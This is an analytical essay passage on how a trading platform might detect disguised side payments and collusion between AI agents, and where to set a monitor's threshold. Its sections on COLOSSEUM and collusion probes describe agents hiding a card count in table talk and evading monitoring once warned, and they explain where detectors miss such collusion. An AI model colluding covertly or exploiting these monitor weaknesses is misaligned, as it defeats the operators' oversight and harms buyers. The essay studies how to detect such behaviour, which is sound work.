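Good benchmarks are hard to find, a problem tax authorities also face when they judge prices inside multinational companies. Economic theory is one possible source, but Liang and Xu's agents shared the surplus more evenly than theory predicted. When delay hurt mainly the buyer, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but the buyer got 40%. If a monitor used the theory as its benchmark, honest deals would look like side payments from sellers to buyers.

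Another possible benchmark is the market average price. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation that penalised pricing agents whenever they charged more than this average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew. But such a rule applies regardless of why a price is high, so it could also penalise an honest seller who charges more for better goods.

### Agents that behave alike

Helpful cooperation is hard to tell from collusion partly because a monitor needs a benchmark for competitive behaviour. Idowu and colleagues warn that new uses of AI may have no reliable benchmark. In public procurement, software trained on past cartel cases can reliably separate collusive tenders from competitive ones, but a new market for agents has no past cases to train a monitor on. If its agents colluded from the first day, the monitor's record of normal prices would already include the bribes.

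The monitor must also distinguish coordination from correlation. Agents that share training data, a similar design or the same information may act alike without any agreement. Suppose ten agents built on one model all judge a job too risky and stay out of the auction. The only remaining bidder wins at a high price, as it would if it had paid the others to stay out. Investigators of the British demolition cartel had emails and notebooks that showed what the firms had agreed. The ten agents would leave no such evidence, but agents that had learned to collude without communicating might leave none either.

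Honest prices can also look consistently wrong when both sides use the same model. If both used Qwen3-Max, which strongly favoured the buyer, a monitor might see many sellers appear to give up nearly all of their gain. Because this bias comes from the model, it persists from one trade to the next and has the same effect as an error in the benchmark.

In Project Deal, sellers using Haiku got $2.68 less on average for the same item than sellers using Opus, which is about 13% of the mean price. If a monitor took its benchmark from Opus sales, and honest prices varied by the 20% assumed above, it would flag 16% of Haiku's individual sales instead of 5%. If it pooled nine sales by each agent, it would flag almost two-thirds of the honest agents that used Haiku, because they bargained poorly.

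Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models for a different reason. They argue that copies of one model are more likely to reach the same collusive price without communicating, and they cite evidence that more diverse groups of agents collude less. But a mixture may also make honest prices vary more, since the models differ in skill. If the standard deviation of those prices rose from 20% to 25%, the detection rate for a 60% side payment in a single trade would fall from 91% to 77%. Mixing models might therefore reduce the number of bribes but cause the monitor to miss a larger share of them.

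## How many flags would be wrong?

An operator with a list of flagged trades needs to know how many of them are bribes. If one trade in 200 on the example platform were a bribe, a monitor could catch 90% of the bribes and still be wrong about 90% of the trades it flags.

### The calculation

Let *p* be the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* transfers, *pN* are disguised side payments, and the monitor flags *D* × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are honest, and it flags *F* × (1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N* and gives the precision:

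precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Here it converts the chance that a bribe is flagged into the chance that a flagged trade is a bribe.

The platform has 100,000 trades a month. If 0.5% of them are disguised side payments, there are 500 bribes and 99,500 honest trades. Assume, as before, that honest prices vary around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 20%, and that a bribe lowers the price by 60% on average. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor catches 91% of the bribes, which gives 456 correct flags. It also flags 5% of the honest trades, which gives 4,975 false ones. Only 8% of its flags are correct. The other rows show what happens as the operator raises the threshold:

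| False-positive rate | Discount that draws a flag | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Bribes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 456 | 4,975 | 8% | 44 |
| 1% | 47% | 375 | 995 | 27% | 125 |
| 0.5% | 52% | 332 | 498 | 40% | 168 |
| 0.1% | 62% | 232 | 100 | 70% | 268 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, precision rises to 40%, but the monitor misses a third of the bribes. For most of its flags to be correct, it has to miss even more. The monitor flags A's $18 sale only in the top row.

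Before the monitor looks at a trade, the odds that it is a bribe are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by *D*/*F*, which is about 18 at a 5% false-positive rate, so they rise to about 18 to 199, or 1 to 11. Although a flag is strong evidence, most flags are wrong because bribes are so rare. For half of the flags to be correct, *D*/*F* would have to be 199, so even a monitor that caught every bribe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

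A 60% discount is also easy to spot, but the $6 bribe that was enough to keep B out of the auction lowered the price by only 20%. If all 500 bribes were that small, the monitor would make 130 correct flags at a 5% false-positive rate, and its precision would be under 3%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise precision only to about 5%, with 29 correct flags and 498 false ones, because most of the bribes would look like ordinary bargains.

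Honest gifts would lower precision at strict thresholds. If one honest exchange in 200 were a gift, the monitor would flag all of these gifts at any threshold in the table, adding almost 500 false flags. At the threshold that otherwise gives a 0.5% false-positive rate, precision would fall from 40% to 25%.

### When bribes are rarer or more common

The base rate of 0.5% is invented, and precision changes greatly with it:

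| Base rate | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 40% |
| 5% | 49% | 87% |

An operator who doesn't know the base rate can't predict a monitor's precision, even if they know its error rates exactly. Precision can also fall because the monitor deters bribery. Suppose it deters nine bribers in ten, so that the base rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. At the stricter setting, its precision drops from 40% to 6%, even though its error rates haven't changed. It still flags about 500 honest trades a month, but it now correctly flags only 33 others.

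*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. The paper's example is a medical test that correctly classifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

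Axelsson then imagines a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the software catches both, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms, so only about 2% of the alarms are correct. Precision reaches 66% only when the false-positive rate falls to one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at that false-positive rate reduces precision only to 58%. The platform's monitor has the same problem. Catching every bribe at a 5% false-positive rate would raise its precision only from 8% to 9%.

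Low precision can also reduce the number of bribes caught, because people stop taking flags seriously. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate one false alarm for every true one, but then cited research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and ships would have lost faith in the system by that point. No one had run such experiments on intrusion detection. But a reviewer who finds 11 honest trades for every bribe may begin to approve every flagged trade, including the bribes.

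Almost all the trades the monitor passes are honest. At the 5% setting, it passes 94,569 trades, and only 44 of them, or about one in 2,100, are bribes. This is mostly because bribes are rare to begin with. Even with no monitor, only one trade in 200 would be a bribe.

### What bank alerts show

Banks have a similar problem on a very large scale. Their software scans customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, and employees review the alerts it raises. If an employee still finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University's school of public affairs, cites another source for its figure that most of these systems have "false-positive rates" of about 90% to 95% on average.

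The best measurement behind numbers of this kind is a survey in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. Nineteen US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of the alerts led to no report. Some reports probably drew on several alerts, which would lower that share towards the white paper's range. The institute lobbies for large banks and wants lighter reporting rules, but counts of alerts and reports are harder to distort than opinions.

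Neither number is a false-positive rate in the sense used here. A bank with a false-positive rate of 95% would flag 95 of every 100 honest transactions and could hardly operate. The white paper's figure is the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. On the platform, that share is 92% when the false-positive rate is 5%, so a bank whose alerts are 92% wrong may not be flagging the great majority of its honest customers. The survey's published results omit the number of transactions the banks scanned, which is needed to calculate their false-positive rate.

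The figure is only a rough measure of precision, because nobody learns the truth about most alerts. An employee may close an alert after finding an innocent explanation or because there isn't enough evidence. An alert about a launderer with convincing paperwork would be counted as false. If many alerts were miscounted this way, precision would be higher than the figure.

The reports that banks file aren't proof of guilt either, as the Bank Policy Institute itself points out. An attorney writing in Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* recalls that many of them described unusual but lawful conduct, and banks have their own reasons to report too much. Counting those reports as crimes is an error in the opposite direction, which makes the alerts look more accurate than they are. Banks chose to report 4% of alerts, but because the size of each error is unknown, the share that involved a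 crime could be higher or lower.

Another possible test is whether a report leads to a police inquiry. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a law enforcement inquiry. But according to official figures in the ABA Banking Journal, published by the American Bankers Association, 16% to 40% of FBI investigations in fiscal 2024, depending on the crime, were linked to a bank filing. Those filings include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as suspicious activity reports.

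The two figures can both be right because they count different things. The 4% is a share of reports, so it resembles precision. The 16% to 40% is a share of investigations, which is closer to a detection rate. With 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in that year, a large share of investigations could use at least one report while nearly all of the reports went unused. Each figure also suits its publisher, since the banks want to file fewer reports and the government agency that collects them wants to show they are useful. A platform operator could likewise advertise the share of bribes its monitor catches and leave out the share of flags that are wrong.

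### Detectors that read agents' messages and actions

Researchers have begun to test collusion detectors on AI agents, so far in tasks without side payments. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared jobs such as assigning software tasks, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. They opened a private channel between two agents in each team. They then used a language model to score the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and calculated from the agents' actions whether the pair had come closer to their own best results than the rest of the team had.

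Across 19 models, the pair's messages did not reliably reflect their actions. With no instruction to favour each other, the pair gained an advantage over their teammates in 11 models, but the message score rose by a point or more in only two. When the pair were told to maximise their joint reward, they gained an advantage in 15 models, and the message score rose by at least a point in 15. Models whose agents gained a larger advantage did not tend to get higher message scores, either with the instruction (correlation −0.14) or without it (−0.24), though with only 19 models neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

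Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". A monitor that read only messages would flag such a pair. If it then treated the pair's next clearance sale as a bribe, it would flag an honest trade. The same monitor would miss other pairs that gained at the team's expense without writing anything suspicious.

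Both measures could also flag honest agents. The count of 11 models includes any advantage above zero, and about half of the models would show one by chance if the private channel had no effect. The channel also let the pair communicate more, which might help two honest agents do their jobs better. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Models whose messages scored higher also tended to be wordier and more willing to coordinate, so the scores may partly reflect a talkative style.

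### Detectors that look inside the model

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to score how much each agent resembles a colluder. A framework called HELIOS combines the information from all the agents into a single verdict on whether some of them are colluding.

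The researchers trained the probes on NARCBench, a set of tests they built for this purpose. In its basic version, four agents vote as a committee, and in half of the runs some of them have instructions to secretly steer the vote. The researchers then tried the probes on different tasks without retraining them. Some involved sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. In another, two agents played blackjack, and one hid the card count in its table talk so the other would know when to bet heavily. A language model that read the blackjack transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs, even when given examples of collusion from the committee task.

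On blackjack, the best probe method for each of four models had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.99 and 1.00. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen collusive run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

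A monitor can have a high AUROC and low precision because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bribe looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest trade, but a platform has 199 honest trades for every bribe. The price monitor in the first table has an AUROC of 0.98, yet only 8% of its flags are correct when its false-positive rate is 5%. The honest trade looks more suspicious than the bribe in about 1.7% of random pairs. With 99,500 honest trades, that means an average of about 1,700 look more suspicious than a randomly chosen bribe.

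AUROC also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, although no operator would use most of that range. Rose and colleagues therefore report how many collusive runs the probes catch when they flag only 1% of honest runs. One method still caught every collusive run on blackjack, but the best method on the sabotage and manipulation tasks caught 38%. If 0.5% of the platform's trades were bribes, a detector that caught 38% of them and flagged 1% of honest trades would make 190 correct flags and 995 false ones, a precision of 16%. Even a detector that caught every bribe would have a precision of only 33% at that false-positive rate.

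These tests are too small to establish a 1% false-positive rate. They included 20 honest runs of blackjack and 36 of the sabotage and manipulation tasks. At 95% confidence, a detector that raised no false alarms in 20 honest runs could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. For 36 runs, the limit is about 8%. At that rate, even if the detector caught every bribe on the platform, 94% of its flags would be wrong.

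A threshold that works in one setting can also fail in another, even when the probe still ranks runs well. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which Das and colleagues told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes ranked the runs about as well as before, but the share of collusive runs above a fixed threshold could drop sharply, which the AUROC alone would not have shown.

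All of those agents had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested whether the probes could detect collusion that nobody had asked for, using a task in which two agents check each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, yet they sometimes approved the work anyway. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something that the researchers counted as collusion. The best of five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing.

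Agents put the collusion into words in only two of those 229 rounds, and the researchers aren't sure whether the agents meant to collude or just showed poor judgement. If it was poor judgement, flagging those rounds would be a false positive. An experiment can't measure false positives well when its designers don't know which cases are honest.

Rose and colleagues also explain why a better method may not solve the problem everywhere. When a monitor knows exactly what collusion looks like, there is a statistical test that catches the most collusion for any given false-positive rate. But a monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding, how often or how strongly, and no test is known to be best in all of these cases. The monitor should look for the single most suspicious event if collusion is rare but leaves a strong signal, and add up the evidence over time if it is constant but faint. On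 the platform, a bribe paid all at once would show up best in the largest discount, while one spread over nine trades would show up better in the average.

A platform would also need access to the agents' activations. Rose and colleagues had this access because they ran openly available models themselves. A trading platform would normally see only the bids and messages that other firms' agents send it, and those firms may not want to share their models' activations.

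### Error rates of cartel screens

Detectors of human bid rigging have better-documented error rates, because investigators and courts have established which tenders were rigged. They rely on screens, statistics that describe the bids in a tender. In a rigged tender, the bids tend to be closer together than usual. The gap between the winner and the runner-up, however, tends to be large compared with the gaps among the losers, as one would expect if the losing bids are cover bids.

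Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, trained software on such statistics from 584 Swiss construction tenders. Depending on the method, the software wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of honest tenders and missed 14% to 17% of rigged ones. By default, it flagged tenders with an estimated probability of collusion of 50% or more. When the researchers raised this threshold to 70%, the software wrongly flagged about 10% of honest tenders and missed about 30% of rigged ones.

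Those cartels included every firm that bid, and a cartel is harder to detect when honest firms bid too. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, found that the older screens classified 61% to 77% of tenders correctly when some bidders weren't in the cartel. Calculating the statistics for every group of three or four bidders in a tender raised this to between 67% and 84%.

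Detection is also harder in new markets. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for software trained and tested on a single cartel, but 70% to 84% across different types of cartel and countries. The lower range is more relevant to a new platform of AI agents.

Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, improved on this by linking tenders that shared many bidders and were held around the same time. They tested the software on each of eight Swiss and Japanese markets in turn, after training it on the other seven. Over all eight tests, it flagged 92% of the rigged tenders and 106 of the 1,168 honest ones (9%). The share of honest tenders flagged ranged from none of 57 in one Japanese market to 18 of 38 in a Swiss one.

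Some of those 106 flags counted as errors may have been correct. A third of them came from a Japanese market where earlier research had found signs that the rigging continued after the cartel officially ended. Imhof and colleagues also tried the software on 1,245 road contracts in California, where no one has found a cartel. The software classed between 94% and 99% of them as competitive, depending on the settings. If none of the contracts were rigged, the false-positive rate was between 1% and 6%.

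The researchers' samples contained far more collusion than an ordinary market probably does. In the Swiss study by Huber and Imhof, 51% of the tenders were rigged, and in the eight markets of Imhof and colleagues it was 60%. The table shows how much this flatters a detector, by applying the same error rates to a market where 0.5% of cases are collusive:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision in the test sample | Precision if 0.5% of cases are collusive |
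|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Imhof, one method at the 50% setting | 18% | 86% | 83% | 2% |
| Huber and Imhof, 70% setting | about 10% | about 70% | 88% | 3% |
| Imhof and colleagues, eight markets | 9% | 92% | 94% | 5% |
| Rose and colleagues, sabotage and manipulation | 1% | 38% | 97% | 16% |

The last column is only an illustration, because bid rigging in construction may be much more common than one tender in 200, and a detector's error rates may change in a new market. If 10% of tenders were rigged, the top detector's precision would be 35%, which might be good enough to decide where to investigate but would be a poor basis for suspending anyone automatically.

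### Side payments and declined purchases

None of these studies measures false positives on side payments, and there may be no study that does. The agents in *COLOSSEUM* could offer favours to persuade each other, but they made no payments. The agents in NARCBench shared a goal and had no need to pay each other. The cartel screens analyse bids, which don't show whether a cheap sale between two bidders was a clearance or a bribe.

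Screens may also be weakest against the kind of collusion that side payments buy. An agent paid to stay out of an auction submits no bid, so there is no cover bid to detect. Imhof and colleagues warn that a cartel relying only on keeping firms out would be difficult or impossible to detect from bid patterns. Some of the Swedish road-building firms in their data had accepted money to stay out of a market, but the published error rates don't report those cases separately.

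Payment companies similarly worry that fraud controls will reject purchases by honest AI shoppers. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* argues that an agent's purchases may look unusual enough to trigger a refusal. It is weak evidence even on fraud, because it gives no measured rate of false declines for agents or people and favours remedies that the payments industry sells, such as secure digital credentials and data shared across payment networks. It is weaker still on side payments, because a bribe leaves different traces from a stolen card.

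According to the article, such errors would be hard to count. A person whose card is refused usually notices and may try again or complain, but an agent may drop the purchase or buy from another merchant without telling its user. The first merchant would then never learn that it had turned away an honest customer.

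## Where should the threshold be set?

Lowering the threshold catches more bribes but flags more honest trades, so an operator has to decide how many honest trades it is willing to flag to catch one more bribe. Researchers who test collusion detectors often avoid this choice by fixing the false-positive rate in advance. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set their threshold so that at most 1% of non-colluding groups are flagged, or 0.1% where they have enough data to measure a rate that low. A fixed rate makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't account for what happens after a flag. A rate of 1% might suit a platform that only reviews suspicious trades but be far too high for one that suspends agents.

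### Weighing the two errors

Suppose for now that agents behave the same way whatever the monitor does. Let *q* be the probability that a particular trade is a disguised side payment, given its price. Flagging the trade has an expected cost of 1 − *q* times the cost of a false positive, and passing it has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*q* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

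Elkan (2001) derives a more general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The general form implies that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose the platform blocks each trade it flags, and blocking an honest one costs $5. Missing a bribe costs $50, of which $30 is what the buyer overpaid in the earlier auction and $20 is the loss from buyers who lose confidence in the platform and leave. The monitor should then flag a trade when the probability that it is a bribe exceeds 5/55, or 9%. If 0.5% of trades are bribes and a bribe lowers the price by 60% on average, a trade reaches that probability when its price is 50% below the benchmark. The monitor therefore flags credits that sell for less than $15, which catches 69% of bribes and flags 0.6% of honest trades. A's clearance sale at $18 has a 2% chance of being a bribe,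 so the monitor doesn't flag it.

| Discount that draws a flag | False-positive rate | Monthly cost of false positives | Monthly cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 33% | 5% | $24,900 | $2,200 | $27,100 |
| 50% | 0.6% | $3,100 | $7,700 | $10,800 |
| 62% | 0.1% | $500 | $13,400 | $13,900 |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor does more harm than having no monitor. At the best threshold, only about a third of the flags are correct, but that is reasonable when a miss does ten times as much harm as a false positive.

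Anyone who sets a fixed false-positive rate is also assuming how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 1% is best on this platform if a miss is about 17 times as bad as a false positive, and a rate of 0.1% is best if a miss is 1.7 times as bad.

If the platform suspends agents instead, a false positive might cost $100. The cut-off probability then rises to 67%, and the monitor flags only prices at least 70% below the benchmark. It flags about 24 honest trades a month, but its detection rate falls to 31%.

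### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if *q* is accurate, as Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) warn in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. Errors often arise because the detector was trained on data with far more collusion than the real market has. Elkan's formula corrects this if only the base rate differs. For example, about half of Huber and Imhof's Swiss tenders were rigged, so a score of 70% from software trained on them would mean a probability of about 1% in a market where 0.5% of tenders were rigged.

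An operator that guesses the base rate wrongly will choose the wrong threshold. If it believes that 5% of trades are bribes when the true figure is 0.5%, it flags too many trades, and its monthly costs rise from $10,800 to $24,000. If it believes the figure is 0.05%, it flags too few, and its monthly costs rise to $15,400. In this example, overestimating the base rate tenfold costs more than underestimating it tenfold.

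Singh and colleagues add a third option, which is to pay a person to review doubtful cases. Suppose a review costs $1 and always gives the right answer. The platform should then pass trades with a probability below 2%, block those above 80% and review the rest. This takes about 2,700 reviews a month and brings the total cost to about $6,600. A review is never worth more than $4.55 here, because that is the highest expected cost of choosing the better of passing and blocking without one. The limit is lower if reviewers make mistakes.

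### What a blocked trade costs

When a monitor blocks an honest $20 trade, the buyer keeps the $20 and the seller keeps the good, so they lose only the surplus from the trade. If the operator counted the whole price as the cost of a false positive, it would set the threshold too high, and the detection rate would fall from 69% to 52%.

The surplus can also exceed the price. Blocking A's $18 clearance sale would cost A and B together the $30 that the credits were worth to B. C would make a $5 profit by selling to B instead, so the overall loss would be $25. The loss would be much smaller if A had time to find another buyer.

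Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same starting point, such as the agents' position before the trade. Against that baseline, blocking an honest trade has a value of zero, and allowing it is worth the surplus the agents gain. If the detector misses a $6 bribe that makes a buyer overpay by $30, the miss costs the buyer $30.

These costs can differ from one trade to the next. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank earns 2% of each legitimate card payment and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing an honest customer costs it $20 in goodwill, and refusing a fraudster saves it $20 by preventing further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A platform could likewise use a lower threshold for trades between agents that are both able to bid for a very large contract, because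 a bribe between them would do more harm.

### When honest agents stop trading

So far, the costs have left out chilling, the loss of honest trades that agents avoid for fear of a flag.

Suppose a flag costs the two parties $100 between them, and they can't tell in advance whether the monitor will flag their trade. They will trade only if

surplus > false-positive rate × penalty

At a false-positive rate of 5%, honest agents trade only if the surplus is more than $5. If surpluses follow an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones) with a mean of $5, 63% of honest trades fall below that limit and never take place. These are the least valuable trades, so they account for only 26% of the total surplus. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the agents need a surplus of more than 50 cents, and the platform loses 10% of its honest trades and 0.5% of their surplus.

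Penalties fall on the trades that still go ahead. The table starts from 99,500 possible honest trades a month, with a total surplus of about $500,000.

| False-positive rate | Honest trades that never happen | Surplus lost with them | Honest trades flagged | Penalties on those trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 59% | 1,347 | $135,000 |
| 5% | 63% | 26% | 1,830 | $183,000 |
| 1% | 18% | 1.8% | 815 | $81,000 |
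| 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 450 | $45,000 |

At a 5% rate, honest agents lose 63% of their potential surplus to lost trades and penalties. Whether the penalties are an overall loss depends on their form. A fine moves money to the platform, which could spend it or give it back, but no one gains what an agent loses through a suspension, and useful work may go undone.

Some honest trades are much more likely to be flagged than others. Suppose the 0.5% rate is an average, and all the risk falls on the tenth of trades that are gifts or clearance sales. Each of these trades then has a 5% chance of being flagged, and a quarter of their surplus is lost. That is 2.6% of the platform's total surplus, more than five times the loss if every trade had the same 0.5% risk.

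Agents that know the threshold could avoid a flag by changing their prices. If the monitor flags credits below $20, A can charge B $20 instead of $18, and they can still trade. The threshold then works as a minimum price, which moves $2 from B to A but prevents the trade only if B is unwilling to pay $20, for example because B would pay at most $19. Agents can't avoid a flag on a gift this way, since charging for it would defeat its purpose.

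### Kaplow's model

Louis Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011) studies this problem for courts. It considers people who may have a chance to do something harmful and others who may have a chance to do something harmless that looks similar. Each person acts only if the private benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Accepting weaker evidence raises the expected penalty for both groups, so it deters more of the harmful acts but also more of the harmless ones.

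In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) gives an example in which a slightly lower threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only people whose benefit from the act is between 100 and 110, because those with less to gain were already deterred and those with more to gain still act. If each act causes harm of 300, deterring one brings a net benefit of almost 200. The lower threshold also raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, which chills acts worth about 11 each. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile if it chills fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful act it deters.

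In the language of side payments, the best threshold is the one at which

*m* × (*h* − *g*) = *n* × *r* × *s*

On the left, *g* is the gain from a collusive deal that the expected penalty barely deters, *m* is the number of deals with gains close to *g*, and *h* is the harm each deal does to others. On the right, *s* is the surplus of an honest trade that narrowly fails to take place, and *n* is the number of honest trades with a surplus close to *s*. The remaining term, *r*, is how much the false-positive rate rises for each point added to the detection rate.

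Suppose an operator lowers its threshold so that the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. With a $100 penalty, the platform loses another 8,600 honest trades a month, worth $6,400 in total. The detection rate for large bribes rises from 66% to 75%, so the expected penalty for paying one rises from $66 to $75. The two bidders in the earlier auction gained $30 between them, so the $66 expected penalty already deterred them from paying a large bribe, and the lower threshold would bring no benefit in their case. But if colluders gained $70 from each of 100 other deals a month at buyers' expense, the lower threshold would stop all of those deals and save buyers $7,000, slightly more than the $6,400 lost to honest agents.

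Kaplow would also subtract the colluders' lost gains, because the model includes everyone's benefits. When collusion only moves money from a buyer to two bidders, only waste, such as a job going to the wrong bidder, remains on the left side of the equation. Kaplow acknowledges that counting wrongdoers' gains is controversial and says the analysis also works without them. An operator that wants to protect its buyers would leave those gains out.

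### Why the probability of guilt drops out

The equation contains no term for the probability that a suspicious trade is a bribe. Suppose 100,000 more honest trades a month come to the platform, each with a surplus of $200. An expected penalty of $1 won't stop any of them, so the number of chilled trades stays the same, and so does the best threshold. But the monitor will wrongly flag some of the new trades, so a smaller share of its flags will be correct. A rule based on the probability of guilt would require a higher threshold, even though the change would neither save an honest trade nor stop a bribe.

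This differs from the rule at the start of the section, which depends entirely on that probability, because a flag has a different effect in each case. If the platform only blocks trades, it stops them regardless of their value, so each false positive loses the average surplus. Blocking 5% of honest trades at random therefore destroys 5% of their surplus. A penalty instead makes agents give up the trades they value least, and at a 5% false positive rate these account for 26% of the surplus. Kaplow draws the same distinction between punishing past conduct and deciding what to allow in future, as when a regulator rules on a merger or a new drug. The probability matters again in the second kind of decision. A suspension does both, since it penalises one trade and prevents later ones.

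The new trades would also affect Kaplow's result if each wrongful penalty were itself a loss to society. The basic model assumes that penalties are fines that cost nothing to impose, and suspensions don't fit that assumption.

### How a higher threshold can punish more honest agents

Raising the threshold makes the monitor less likely to flag each honest trade. It also brings back honest trades that agents had avoided for fear of being flagged, and the monitor will wrongly flag some of those. In the last table, cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% increases the number of honest trades flagged from 1,347 to 1,830. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, proves the exact condition under which wrongful flags increase in this way. With exponentially distributed surpluses, they increase whenever the expected penalty is larger than the mean surplus, which here means a false-positive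 rate above 5%. An operator therefore can't judge its threshold by counting wrongful flags.

### Larger penalties and refused bribes

Kaplow also finds that a fine should be as large as possible, with the threshold raised to keep deterrence constant. Suppose the two bidders switch to the smaller bribe, which lowers the price by only 20%. Their joint gain is still $30, so a $100 penalty deters them only if the monitor detects at least 30% of such bribes. That requires a false-positive rate of 6.4%, at which the platform loses 72% of honest trades and 36% of their surplus. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor detects less than 2% of these bribes, but a penalty of $1,640 deters the bidders equally well. The platform then loses 28% of honest trades and only 4% of their surplus. The higher threshold reduces these losses because the strongest evidence best separates bribes from honest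 trades.

This argument works only if agents care only about average costs and the platform can collect the fine. A small firm might turn down a trade worth $5 to avoid even a slight risk of losing $1,640. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy an agent, or change it slightly, at almost no cost. An owner might therefore abandon an agent that owes a large fine and start another, unless the platform can make the owner pay.

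Deterrence also depends on how often agents that refuse a bribe are penalized. In the simplest version of Kaplow's model, people who do nothing wrong can still face a penalty, so they are deterred only by the added risk from doing wrong. Mohsin and Rahman tested detectors on agents that had been instructed to collude in a committee vote. Their version of one published detector, which looks for unusual activity inside the model, flagged 88% of the agents that colluded and 85% of those that refused. If each flag carried a $100 penalty, the expected penalty would be $88 for colluding and $85 for refusing, which would deter only collusion worth less than $3 to the agent. Changing the threshold would do little to help, because the detector responded mostly to the instruction, which both groups had received.

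### Two objections

An operator would struggle to find the numbers these rules need, because it cannot see the surplus from a trade or the trades that never happen. Kaplow concedes that the quantities are hard to measure and vary between settings, but argues in *Burden of Proof* that a rule based on the probability of guilt needs almost the same information, except for the size of the harm. The designer of such a rule must know how people respond to the threshold in order to know how many honest and harmful acts will come before a court.

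That reply works better for courts than for a platform that is only deciding about today's trades. If the platform has checked enough past trades, it can estimate the probability from them without knowing why agents made them. It needs a model of agents' behaviour only when it wants to change the threshold or the penalty. Even then, rough estimates can be enough to rule out some choices. If the mean surplus is close to $5, a $100 penalty with a 5% false-positive rate will prevent a large share of honest trade.

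The other objection is that Kaplow's rule could require a platform to suspend an agent that is probably innocent, because suspending agents on such weak evidence deters others. Many people would call this unjust, however large the total benefit. *Burden of Proof* cites legal scholars who hold this kind of view, including one who considers the effect on accidents irrelevant to how much proof a court should require.

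Kaplow answers by citing the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the philosopher Robert Nozick. Laplace compared a citizen's risk of being wrongly convicted with the risk of being the victim of a crime that a wrongful acquittal had encouraged. Nozick likewise favoured the system that minimises a person's total risk of undeserved harm from these two sources. These arguments are strongest when the same people face both risks. On the platform, missed bribes harm buyers, while false positives harm the owners of honest trading agents. Some firms may be in both groups, but a firm that only sells credits risks suspension and gets little of the protection.

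The number of wrongful penalties isn't enough to choose a threshold either. At a 10% false-positive rate, the monitor flags fewer honest trades than at 5% because fewer honest trades take place, but each honest agent that still trades is twice as likely to be wrongly penalized. An operator could address this by suspending agents only when a bribe is more likely than not, but in the example at the start of this section, that rule would cut the detection rate from 69% to 40%.

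### When to be strict and when to be lenient

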